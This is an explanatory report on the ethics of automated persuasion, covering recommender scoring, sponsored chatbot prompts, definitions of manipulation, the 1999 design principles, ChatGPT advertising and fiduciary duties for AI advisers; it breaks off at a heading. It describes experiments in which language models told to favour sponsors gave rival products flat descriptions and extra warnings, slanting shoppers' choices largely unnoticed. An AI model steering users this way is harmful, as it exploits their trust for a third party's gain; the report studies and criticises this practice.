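# The ethics of automated persuasion: whose interests persuaders serve and how recommendations should be shared

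## What automated persuasion is and whose interests it touches

Automated persuasion is the use of a system that chooses and delivers messages or options to change people's attitudes or behaviour. An online shop does it with a list of recommended products, a fitness app with a prompt to go for a walk, and a chatbot with a suggestion about which flight to book. The ethical debate about such systems goes back to the 1990s. In 1999 two writers on the ethics of software imagined a household financial planning program that persuades its users to invest in the stock market. They then supposed that its makers had agreed with certain companies to push those companies' stocks.

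The parties in this example appear in nearly every later case. The makers are the *owner*, which is the organisation that builds or deploys the system and sets its aims. The program is the *persuader*, and the household is the *user*. Every company whose shares the program might recommend is a *provider*, and those that pay for promotion are *sponsors*. Rival providers, whose shares may have suited the household better, lose a buyer without learning why. There are also third parties who never use the program, such as the relatives who would have to help if the household lost its savings.

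A human stockbroker who earns a bonus for selling particular shares is in much the same position. Both cases involve a *conflict of interest*, because what makes money for the owner or sponsor can differ from what is best for the user. This does not always cause harm, since the sponsored stock may be the best one on offer, but the household cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether it is.

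The users of a persuasive system can be workers as well as customers. *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019) retells the case of Uber's app for drivers, which used to show coloured maps of rising demand with the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 Uber removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers had learned to head for the red zones, and the new maps still drew them there with no guarantee of what they would earn. Passengers who find a car sooner as a result are third parties who benefit.

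### Persuasion and its neighbours

The systematic study of persuasive computers began with B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford. According to MIT Technology Review (2010), he coined the name "captology", from "computers as persuasive technology", as a graduate student in 1993. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) presented the word to researchers who study how people use computers. His later book, *Persuasive Technology*, traced the practice back to the late 1970s and a program that taught adolescents about smoking and drugs.

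*Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. An attempt requires intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. On Fogg's account, computers have no intentions either, and the intent behind a persuasive computer comes from the people who make it, give it to someone else or take it up themselves. Someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating chooses the aim, but when a mother gives her son an electronic organiser, she chooses it for him. One product can also involve several intents at once, as when a person downloads an app to sleep better and its maker wants to sell a sleep course.

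Fogg's scheme identifies whose aim a system serves, but not whether that aim is good. Bran Knowles, a Lancaster University researcher quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology*, complained that designers in Fogg's tradition did not have to justify the behaviour they chose to promote, while users had to assume it was correct.

Persuasion in this broad sense includes giving someone good reasons, which hardly anyone objects to. *Coercion*, at the far end, is the use of force or of a threat so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to resist it. A *nudge*, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or much changing what they cost. Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges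 to benefit the person nudged, but *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) points out that airline websites use the same techniques to sell extras that passengers do not need.

Defenders of nudging argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level, just as something has to be at the top of a list of search results. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The reply seems right, but it shows only that an owner is responsible for a deliberate ranking, not that every deliberate ranking is wrong.

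*Manipulation* is the hardest of these terms to define. In this report it means influence that gets round a person's judgement, for example by deceit or by exploiting a weakness, but philosophers disagree about what getting round someone's judgement involves. Three hypothetical sales tactics illustrate the disagreement. One app hides an advertisement in a page of health tips, another sends daily reminders until the user gives in and buys, and a chatbot says openly that it has a sponsor but plays down every rival product.

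Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers the disguised advertisement but not the nagging app, whose daily reminders are hard to overlook. Whether it covers the chatbot is unclear, because the sponsor is in plain view but the slant is not. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, feel an unfitting emotion or attend to the wrong thing. This definition covers the chatbot but also leaves out the nagging app. A pressure account includes the nagging app, since it makes refusal burdensome but not impossible, but leaves out the disguised advertisement. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers all three cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Some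 philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, conclude that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases merely resemble one another to varying degrees.

Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are negligent, in that they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the target. This account suits software particularly well, because an owner who tunes a system to raise purchases without ever asking how it does so would count as a manipulator, even if they never planned to deceive anyone.

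### How a persuader works, and where the owner comes in

A recommender system picks out, from a catalogue too long to read, the few items to show a particular person. It gives each candidate a score for that user and displays the items in order of score. The score may estimate how much the user will like an item, or how closely the item matches a request. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built a simple system of the matching kind for an experiment with 5,495 e-books. They joined each book's title, authors, genres and description into one text, and a language model turned the text into a vector, a list of numbers in which similar meanings point in similar directions. The shopper's request became a vector $q$ in the same way, and the software ranked each book $b$ by the cosine of the angle between the two:

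$$\text{score}(q,b)=\frac{q\cdot b}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Money does not appear in that formula, but an owner has several places to put it. The owner decides which items enter the catalogue and which the system filters out. It decides what the score should predict, and a system that predicts purchases will not always rank items as one that predicts satisfaction would. It can also add profit to the score directly. Jesse and Jannach describe recommenders that weigh the company's profit against the value to the shopper, and a simple version would look like this:

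$$s(u,i)=(1-\lambda)\,r(u,i)+\lambda\,m(i)$$

Here $r(u,i)$ is how well item $i$ suits user $u$, $m(i)$ is what the owner earns from it, and $\lambda$ is the weight the owner gives to its own earnings. Take one item with a fit of 0.9 and earnings of 0.1, and another with a fit of 0.8 and earnings of 0.6. At $\lambda=0.1$ the better-fitting item ranks higher, by 0.82 to 0.78. At $\lambda=0.2$ the more profitable item ranks higher, by 0.76 to 0.74. The user sees a list in both cases and cannot work out $\lambda$ from it. Once the items are ranked, a badge such as "Amazon's Choice" can make one stand out from its neighbours. Jesse and Jannach note that it is not always clear whether the highlighted option is the best one for the user.

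With a chatbot that promotes products, the owner instead writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the language model receives before the user's message and that the user does not normally see. For *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such prompts for an imaginary flight-booking site. One cast the model as a travel assistant and included the instruction "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", followed by the names of three airlines. The model then received the traveller's request and the available flights, and wrote its answer. The researchers phrased the instruction as encouragement so that the model remained free to recommend a cheaper flight.

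With a larger catalogue, the model searches before it recommends. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the model turned the shopper's messages into search queries and got back the five best-matching books for each. The researchers had randomly marked one of the five as sponsored. The model then presented the books in a row that the shopper could swipe through. The owner's interest could therefore shape the instructions, the search results, the order of the books and the description of each one. The same model both chose the books and described them.

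The experiment also separates some of these steps. One in five books was sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. On an ordinary search page with the sponsored books moved up, 22.4% of participants chose one. When the chatbot placed them first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the model to persuade, 61.2% did. In this setting, the owner's interest affected choices much more through wording than through position, so checking only the order of the results would have missed most of the effect. Much of the difference came from how the models described the other books, which got brief, flat descriptions and more warnings. The models rarely made things up. Position may well matter more in a long list than in a row of five, and a free choice of e-book is a low-stakes decision.

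Owners can also promote a brand without a written instruction that an auditor could read. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes an intervention in the process that generates the text. The stronger the intervention, the more prominent the chosen brand becomes in the answers. Commercial systems also use the conversation to choose advertisements. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google reports using both the user's query and the generated answer to serve advertisements in its AI search summaries, and Microsoft describes using signals from the conversation to make advertisements more relevant.

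### What automation adds

A good salesman also remembers his customers and chooses his words, but he cannot talk to a million of them at once. In *Measuring Automated Influence*, Susser and Grimaldi (2021) argue that automated persuasion is of special concern because it combines individual tailoring with massive scale. They cite a study in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, although fewer than one viewer in a hundred bought anything. The campaign reached over 3.5 million people, so even one buyer in a thousand would mean 3,500 buyers.

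Personal data lets automated persuaders tailor their pitch to each person, whereas scale alone would give everyone the same one. Susser asks readers to imagine a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each person who walks in. His real-world example is Garmin's fitness app. When the app detected that someone had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the drop beside a list of healthy work habits. One item on the list was an advertisement for a $40 sleep program, timed using the person's data and disguised as health advice.

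In *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg put persistence first among the advantages computers have over human persuaders. Software can ask for the tenth time without growing tired or embarrassed, as a person would. He also warned that a technology's novelty can mask its persuasive intent and that persuaders can exploit the good reputation of computers. A car buyer knows that the salesman works on commission, and can watch his face. A chatbot has no face to watch, and it may have just spent half an hour helping the user with homework. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of the participants whom the chatbot was actively persuading reported noticing any bias.

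Automated persuasion does not always work. In the research that Susser and Grimaldi reviewed, some studies found little evidence that targeting helps, others found significant effects, and some found that it backfires when people feel intruded upon. They add that much of the ethical worry does not depend on whether the persuasion succeeds. An app that collects intimate data to sell a sleep course has taken something from the user even if the user never buys the course.

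### Serving someone and sharing things out

These cases raise two questions. The first is whom the persuader serves when the interests of its owner, its users and others diverge. The second is how it distributes recommendations, both among the users who receive them and among the providers who depend on them. An honest answer to the first question does not necessarily settle the second.

A recommendation system can serve every user well and still give the people it recommends grounds for complaint. Suppose a system with no sponsors ranks plumbers only by how well each will serve the customer, and it scores one plumber at 0.91 and another in the same town at 0.90. It will put the first plumber at the top every time. If most people call the first name on the list, that plumber gets most of the work and the other struggles, over a difference that no customer would notice and that may be an error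 in the estimate. The second plumber's complaint is about *exposure*, the share of users' attention that an item receives.

An assistant can also treat sellers even-handedly without helping buyers. In the flight-booking experiment, Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random for every trial, so no airline had a built-in advantage over many trials. But each traveller still faced an assistant instructed to favour the much more expensive ticket.

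*Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a company putting advertising into an AI assistant has to decide how capable to make the version with ads and how much to charge people to avoid them. Disinterested advice could then become something better-off users buy, even if the company deceives nobody.

There are four positions on these questions. The most permissive is that an owner may use a persuader for the owner's own ends, as advertisers and salespeople always have, as long as it respects ethical limits such as the eight design principles of 1999. A stricter one is that anyone who advises people while knowing far more than they do owes them loyalty, much as a lawyer does a client, and may not promote a sponsor when doing so harms them. A third is that a persuader should share recommendations fairly among all the users, providers and third parties they affect, because the user is not the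 only person with a claim. The last is that the main wrong is the power automated persuasion gives its owners over people who have no say in how it is used, even if every recommendation is good.

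## The view that a persuader may serve its owner within ethical limits

The most permissive of the four positions holds that an owner may build a persuader for the owner's benefit, as long as the motive, methods and outcome would be acceptable if a person were doing the persuading. Most people who try to persuade others hope to gain something, and nobody expects a shopkeeper recommending a cheese or a job applicant talking up his strengths to be neutral. On this view, the makers of the household financial program may take a commission for promoting certain stocks, but they may not lie about the stocks or ignore the risk that a family will lose its savings.

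### Why selling for profit can be good for buyers

Honest selling gives buyers information. Someone who has slept badly for years may first hear of a sleep course from an advertisement, and the company that paid for it would have had little reason to tell her without the hope of profit. Advertising can also help new sellers, since a recommender that learns from past sales has little basis for recommending a product nobody has bought yet. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements can help small businesses and emerging brands compete.

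Advertisers also pay for services that some users could not afford. OpenAI, which charges $8 a month for its low-cost subscription, ChatGPT Go, argues that access to capable AI will affect whether the technology spreads opportunity or reinforces existing divides. It says advertising revenue lets people who pay little or nothing use the technology more. Anthropic accepts much of the general point, though it refuses to put advertisements in its chatbot Claude and so has less reason to defend advertising than a company that sells it. In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic grants that advertising drives competition, helps people discover products and lets firms offer email and social media for free.

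It is less clear that users regard self-interested persuasion as ordinary. Branch, Beaton and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Ethics in Persuasive User Interfaces*, surveyed staff and students at an American university about mock-ups of a page for choosing snacks. They told one group that the designers wanted to help manufacturers sell snacks. Of the 110 people in that group, 73 called the motive morally questionable, 31 called it neutral and 6 called it admirable. They told another group that the aim was to encourage healthy snacking, and most of that group approved.

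Some respondents may have objected to snack food rather than to profit, and people can dislike a motive without thinking it is always wrong to act on it. Still, defenders of the permissive view cannot rely on common opinion alone. They need to explain which self-interested persuasion is acceptable.

### Motives, methods and outcomes

*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999), which introduced the financial planning program, also gives such an account. It evaluates an act of persuasion by the persuader's motivation, the methods used and the outcome, and a fault in any of these can make the act wrong.

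Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander distinguish motivation from intent. In their example, three people each urge a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables. One wants the stranger to have a better life, another has to bring in money for the family farm, and the third secretly hopes the stranger will eat a bad piece of fruit and fall ill. All three have the same intent, because they want the stranger to do the same thing, but their motives differ. The first motive is laudable, they write, and the third is problematic. They place the farmer's in "a more neutral zone", where the judgment depends more on methods, outcomes and a culture's attitude to commerce.

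Nearly all commercial persuasion, like the farmer's, is motivated by revenue. That motive does not make the persuasion wrong, but it does not excuse misconduct. A farmer or a well-wisher who frightened the stranger with exaggerated stories about vitamin deficiency would be acting badly.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander judge persuaders partly by whether they could have foreseen the outcome. In their view, the persuader is not to blame if the stranger takes the advice, eats a kumquat and dies of an allergic reaction, because few people have that allergy. They would blame the persuader if the allergy were common. In general, they hold that designers deserve blame for bad results they intended or could reasonably have predicted, but praise only for good results they intended, not for good side effects they could have predicted.

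This rule is stricter for an automated persuader than the kumquat example suggests. One person giving advice to one stranger can reasonably ignore a danger that affects one person in 10,000. An owner whose app urges ten million people to do something should expect about 1,000 of them to be at risk. The owner may not know who they are, but it may have the data to find them.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander held, like Fogg, that computers had no intentions of their own, and concluded that a computer could not be a moral agent or be blamed for what it does. They give the example of an automated Volkswagen factory that unexpectedly sped up in 1991 and sent cars off the line into a wall. If a slot machine with a gripping story entices people to gamble away their savings, those who made it and those who bought it are responsible. The gamblers share the responsibility, because people remain responsible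 for their choices even when they have been persuaded.

Holding purchasers accountable matters now that many companies build their assistants on another firm's language model. A travel site that instructs such a model to favour certain airlines cannot pass the blame to the model's developer. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also hold programmers accountable, more so than an artist who paints a billboard, because a program takes an active part in the persuasion.

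Language models complicate the idea of intent, since a model can come up with a sales tactic that nobody wrote down. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, report that most machine ethicists and policymakers still hold the designers or deployers responsible, but that legal tests of intent may fail when a system is unpredictable. The standard of reasonable prediction helps here because, after the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an owner who tells a model to persuade can reasonably predict that it might talk down rival products.

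### The eight principles

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander turned their analysis into eight principles for the people who create persuasive technology. In paraphrase:

1. **Outcomes.** Do not aim at a result that would be unethical if it came about without the technology, or without any persuasion.
2. **Motivations.** Do not act from a motive that would be unethical behind more traditional persuasion.
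3. **Predictable effects.** Consider, deal with and take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
4. **Respect for privacy.** Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own.
5. **Third parties and personal data.** Closely scrutinise any technology that passes personal information about a user to someone else.
6. **Disclosure.** Tell users your motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
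7. **Accuracy.** Do not misinform users in order to persuade them.
8. **The golden rule.** Do not try to persuade anyone of something that you would not consent to be persuaded of yourself.

The paper defends most of these principles as rules that do more good than harm if people always follow them. It also suggests treating them as risk factors, so that a design becomes more suspect with each principle it violates.

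The two privacy principles differ in who receives the information. A bathroom sink that scolds a child for leaving the water running uses what it detects on the spot. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call this a "little sister" technology. A restaurant sink that tells the employer which workers didn't wash their hands is a "big brother" technology. The accuracy principle rests partly on people's trust in computers.

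Together, the principles forbid many commercial practices. Garmin's disguised advertisement for a sleep program breaks the disclosure principle. The makers of the financial program would have to tell the household about their arrangement with the companies whose stocks they promote. The exception for ethical goals would probably not help them. Sales might well fall if users knew about the commission, but that would be because users consider it relevant.

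Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander say that scrutiny of persuasive technology must centre on its methods, but their principles on methods cover only privacy, disclosure and accuracy. The nagging app violates none of these principles as long as it is open and truthful. The golden rule forbids it only if its maker would refuse to buy the product.

### The trouble with the golden rule

The golden rule judges persuasion by what the makers would accept for themselves, so its result depends on what the makers are like. Suppose the founder of a trading app loves risk and keeps all his savings in volatile stocks. He would gladly let someone persuade him to buy more, so the rule allows him to push them on a retired couple. People who build and sell a product tend to be enthusiastic about it, and the rule restrains enthusiasts least. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander admit that their first privacy principle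 has a similar weakness, because designers who care little about their own privacy might not adequately respect other people's.

The rule can also forbid too much. In the authors' example, a father who smokes a pack a day designs a technology to persuade his teenage son to stop smoking. The father would not himself consent to being persuaded to quit, so he breaks the rule, although his aim is plainly good. The authors reply that a design that breaks one principle needs closer scrutiny but is not necessarily wrong. That is a sensible answer about the father, but in giving it they concede that a maker's own consent is a poor guide to what is good for someone else.

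Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander support the rule with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to from behind a *veil of ignorance*, not knowing whether they were rich or poor or which ethnic group they belonged to. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander imagine someone who writes rules for persuasion without knowing whether she will be the persuader or the person persuaded. She would want the persuasion to benefit both.

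This argument supports a better principle than the one derived from it. Behind the veil of ignorance, the founder of the trading app has to consider that he might be one of the retired couple, with their savings and fear of loss, so he cannot decide by his own taste for risk alone.

But this veil covers only the owner and the user. Rawls's version covered everyone in society, while this one leaves out rival sellers and bystanders. Suppose that a sponsored recommendation gains the owner 3 units and the user 1, but loses a rival seller 5. Someone who might be either the owner or the user would gain in both cases, so she would agree to it. If she were equally likely to be the owner, the user or the rival, she would lose a third of a unit on average, and 5 units if she turned out to be the rival.

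The other principles give bystanders some protection. An owner who must answer for all reasonably predictable outcomes cannot ignore the relatives who will support a ruined household. The principles protect rivals less, because losing a sale to a competitor is a normal result of trade that nobody would call unethical. A defender of the view can reply that a shop has no duty to recommend the shop next door. That reply is convincing for one shop among many, but much less so for a recommender that most customers in a town use to find a plumber.

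### Possible repairs

An obvious fix is to replace the maker's consent with the user's. The question for the trading app would then be whether this couple, with their circumstances and values, would agree to the persuasion if they understood it. This resolves the enthusiast's case, but not that of the smoker's son, who might well refuse persuasion that would do him good.

Another repair is to put everyone affected behind the veil. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander summarise Rawls as saying that people would accept only rules that benefit them whoever they turn out to be. If we apply that test to each sale, it forbids nearly all selling, because some rival usually loses. The test works better on general practices. A seller who does not know which seller she will be could accept honest competition, since she will win some customers and lose others. She would have more reason to hesitate over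 a practice that always gives the top place to the highest bidder, because she might never be able to afford it. This repair narrows what the permissive view allows, since the owner must justify its practice to people it has no dealings with.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues collected philosophical objections to influence and sorted them into five groups, whose initials give the SHAPE framework its name. Like defenders of the permissive view, they presume that influence is acceptable unless something makes it wrong. The table compares their groups with the 1999 principles.

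| Group | What may make the influence wrong | Nearest principles of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The person is not fully aware of the intent or of the means | Disclosure, accuracy |
| Harm | It causes harm | Outcomes, predictable effects |
| Agency | It removes options, attaches costs or offers to them, lacks consent, bypasses reason or is hard to resist | None |
| Privacy | It breaches an understanding about the use of personal information, or is bound up with mass surveillance | The two privacy principles |
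| Exogeneity | It puts other interests above the person's own, or gives one group power over another | The golden rule, in part |

The agency group covers the nagging app, which was previously missed, because the app's daily reminders make refusing burdensome. Under this group, the relevant consent is that of the person being influenced. According to the paper, informed consent is also hard to get for AI systems, because ordinary users may not understand them and may have no comparable alternative.

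*Exogeneity* goes further than the golden rule. Under this objection, influence can be wrong just because it advances someone else's interests over the user's, even if the user is no worse off and the influencer gains nothing. Suppose the financial program recommends a sponsored stock that does reasonably well, when it could have recommended one that suited the household better. The makers might be happy to own the sponsored stock themselves, so they pass the golden rule, but the objection still applies. An owner may still profit, but it may not put its profit ahead of the user's interests, a requirement already close to a duty of loyalty.

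SHAPE does not settle hard cases and is not meant to. It lists reasons why influence *might* be unethical, and notes that some influence on the list is fine, such as offering a salary to get someone to work. It gives no method for weighing one objection against another. It also does not discuss rival sellers, although it counts unfairness as a kind of harm.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's introduction of advertising is a large-scale example of the permissive view. On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults using ChatGPT's free version or the Go subscription. The most important of its published principles is *answer independence*, which means that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. They would appear separately with a clear label. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let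 users turn off personalisation, keep offering a paid version without advertisements, and not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company would match advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements, so a person looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI excluded users it believed to be under 18 and kept advertisements away from subjects such as health and politics. Free users could opt out if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

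Money helps to decide which advertisement appears. OpenAI told users in February that the most relevant one would come first if several advertisers were competing. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, written for advertisers, describes "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. In the textbook form of such an auction, each advertiser $i$ has a bid $b_i$ and a relevance score $q_i$, and the highest product $b_i q_i$ wins. The winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up:

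$$p=\frac{b_2\,q_2}{q_1}$$

Suppose an auction scores each advertiser by multiplying its bid by its relevance. One advertiser bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5, and another bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2. The first wins by 1.5 to 1.0 and pays $2. If the second raised its bid to $8, it would win despite being much less relevant. OpenAI has not published its exact formula, but says that it aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. Advertisers and users correspond to the persuader and the persuaded, the two positions behind the 1999 veil of ignorance. Neither position includes a rival that cannot afford to bid.

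This calculation is not supposed to affect the answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another searches for suitable advertisements, using a language model to interpret the chat and suggest candidates. An advertisement below the answer does not change the chatbot's wording, which was the sponsor's main means of influence in the e-book experiment.

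The arrangement meets the eight principles fairly well. OpenAI labels the advertisements and lets users see why one appeared. Privacy is harder to judge, because the company does not give conversations to advertisers but does use them to decide whose advertisement to show, so it fits neither the "little sister" nor the "big brother" category. The golden rule adds almost nothing, since a company that believes "the best ads are useful, entertaining" would presumably be happy to see them.

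Much also depends on promises that users cannot check. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without giving figures. Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of whether the answers were independent, because users often fail to notice a slant, as in the e-book experiment, and can go on trusting an assistant that is working against them.

### How things stood in late 2026

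OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. On 31 August 2026, the company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ChatGPT Ads covered 89 countries.

These figures suggest that advertising, though defended as a way to pay for access, was not yet covering much of the cost of free use. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so advertising was bringing in roughly a dollar a year for each of them, compared with $96 for a year of Go. The comparison is rough because many of those users paid for a higher tier without advertisements or lived where OpenAI had not yet launched them. The Daily Upside notes that in April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026,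 which would have required a steep rise in the last four months of the year. To pay for free access on this scale through advertising, OpenAI will probably have to show more advertisements or charge advertisers more.

OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual ad format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI had already said in January that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions, and in August that it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with them. A sponsor that can converse with users regains the control over wording that answer independence took away, even if every message is labeled.

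Google has moved more slowly with its own chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google insisted it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. By December it was preparing them. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that the company wanted to make up for slower growth in its advertising business. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a vacancy for an engineering director who would develop advertisements that draw on several messages in a chat. Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the work. The vacancy does not show that Google has launched such advertisements, but it strongly suggests that January's assurance was not a lasting policy.

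Anthropic, by contrast, said in February that Claude would remain free of advertisements. Its main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertising would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. OpenAI's rules address part of this concern by keeping advertisements out of answers and away from health topics. Anthropic argues that even separate advertisements give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend with its assistant, and that the boundaries around advertising tend to weaken once revenue targets depend on it.

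The record so far supports this prediction only in part. OpenAI has expanded its ad formats, markets and targeting tools, but in August it repeated that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic has interests too. It earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing advertisers than a company with a billion mostly non-paying users would. Subscriptions also reward a company for keeping customers, so Anthropic overstates its case when it says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Anthropic says that other firms might reasonably decide differently, and that it will explain its reasons if it has to revisit the policy.

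Anthropic does not object to commerce itself, and plans to let Claude compare products and complete purchases when the user, rather than an advertiser, starts the exchange. An assistant is working for the user when it responds to a request for running shoes, but Anthropic argues that it is working at least partly for someone else if an advertiser prompts the suggestion.

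## The view that a persuader owes loyalty to the person it persuades

A stricter view holds that if a system presents itself as an adviser, its owner should make it act for the user, as a doctor acts for a patient or a lawyer for a client, because that is what people can expect of an adviser. The owner may still make money, but on this view telling the truth about a sponsor isn't enough, because people often take advice when they can't judge the matter for themselves.

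Imagine a baker who has used a general-purpose assistant for eight months to keep her accounts and plan her orders. She asks it where to borrow $40,000 to open a second shop. A credit union would charge her 11% a year and pays the assistant's owner nothing. An online lender would charge 18% and pays the owner $600 for every borrower it gains. If she repays the whole sum with interest after a year, the online loan costs her $2,800 more. (Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, uses a similar case, in which payday lenders fund a platform that gives advice on small-business loans.)

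Under the 1999 principles, the owner could probably promote the online lender as long as it disclosed the fee and stated the interest rate accurately, but a loyal adviser could not promote it just to earn the $600.

### What makes an adviser a fiduciary

Lawyers call someone with obligations of this kind a *fiduciary*, from the Latin word for trust. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) lists four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel thought all fiduciary relationships share. The fiduciary offers a useful service, usually one that takes expertise. The fiduciary needs power over the client's property or affairs to perform it. Handing over that power puts the client at risk, and monitoring the work would cost the client too much.

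A fiduciary has two main duties. The duty of care requires competence and diligence, while the duty of loyalty forbids the fiduciary to exploit the position for their own benefit or someone else's. Boine illustrates the difference with an example from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards. The retailer Target worked out which of its customers were pregnant and sent them coupons, which some of them found unsettling. Target then hid the coupons among irrelevant ones, for things like wine glasses and lawnmower blades, so that the women would use them and become regular customers. This injured no one in the sense that matters for the duty of care, but Hartzog and Richards call it a clear case of disloyalty because Target exploited what it knew about its customers for its own advantage.

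A fiduciary can also be disloyal without making the client worse off. Lange (2026) explains in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a trustee breaches her duty if she puts the trust's money into a business that also earns money for her, even when the investment does well. She wrongs the beneficiary by deciding under a conflict of interest, because the beneficiary cannot rely on such judgment, however well a particular decision turns out. Boine adds that the trustee must give up the profit.

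*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) presents an economic argument for fiduciary duties alongside the argument from vulnerability. The baker cannot write a contract that covers every question she might ask her assistant and every way its owner might slant the answer. A duty of loyalty fills the gaps with the terms she would have insisted on if bargaining had taken no time, effort or money. The same theory predicts that loyal advisers will charge more, to make up for the profitable opportunities they have to turn down.

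### Companies that hold personal data

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied these ideas to internet companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). When he announced the article, Balkin (2015) defined an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties about information because of the relationship in which they obtained it. Doctors and lawyers are the traditional examples. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position, since they encourage people to trust them but keep their operations secret. He allowed that their duties might be narrower than a doctor's, depending on the business and the kind of trust it invites. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) put more weight on power, arguing that companies use personal data to predict and control what people do and to sell others access to those people.

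Under Balkin's theory, an owner would clearly be wrong to tell the online lender how short of cash the baker was so that the lender could raise her rate. The theory's implications are less clear for an owner that recommends the same lender to everybody without using personal data.

More than a dozen Democratic senators backed a bill to make online companies fiduciaries for their users. According to *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022), privacy law had not yet imposed a duty of loyalty, but lawmakers were seriously considering one.

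The best-known objection is that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium: A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, point out that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little economic reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison with doctors. A doctor needs private facts to make an individual judgment about each patient, whereas Facebook provides a communications network and demands personal data as a condition of using it.

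Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* answers the legal half of this objection. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If a company owed duties to its users, a director who deliberately ignored those duties could be personally liable, even if ignoring them raised profits. Tuch says that financial firms have long worked under comparable duties and that no court has found the conflict Khan and Pozen describe. He also argues that a company's self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties on it, since people don't need protection from an adviser who has no temptation to act against their interests.

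Tuch seems right about the law. The economic worry is harder to dismiss, because a vague duty makes it easy for a company to comply grudgingly. Tuch himself says that supporters need to specify the duties in more detail. The comparison with doctors has become easier to defend since Khan and Pozen wrote about Facebook, because an assistant that reads the baker's accounts and tells her where to borrow is giving an individual judgment that requires private facts.

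### Loyal assistants

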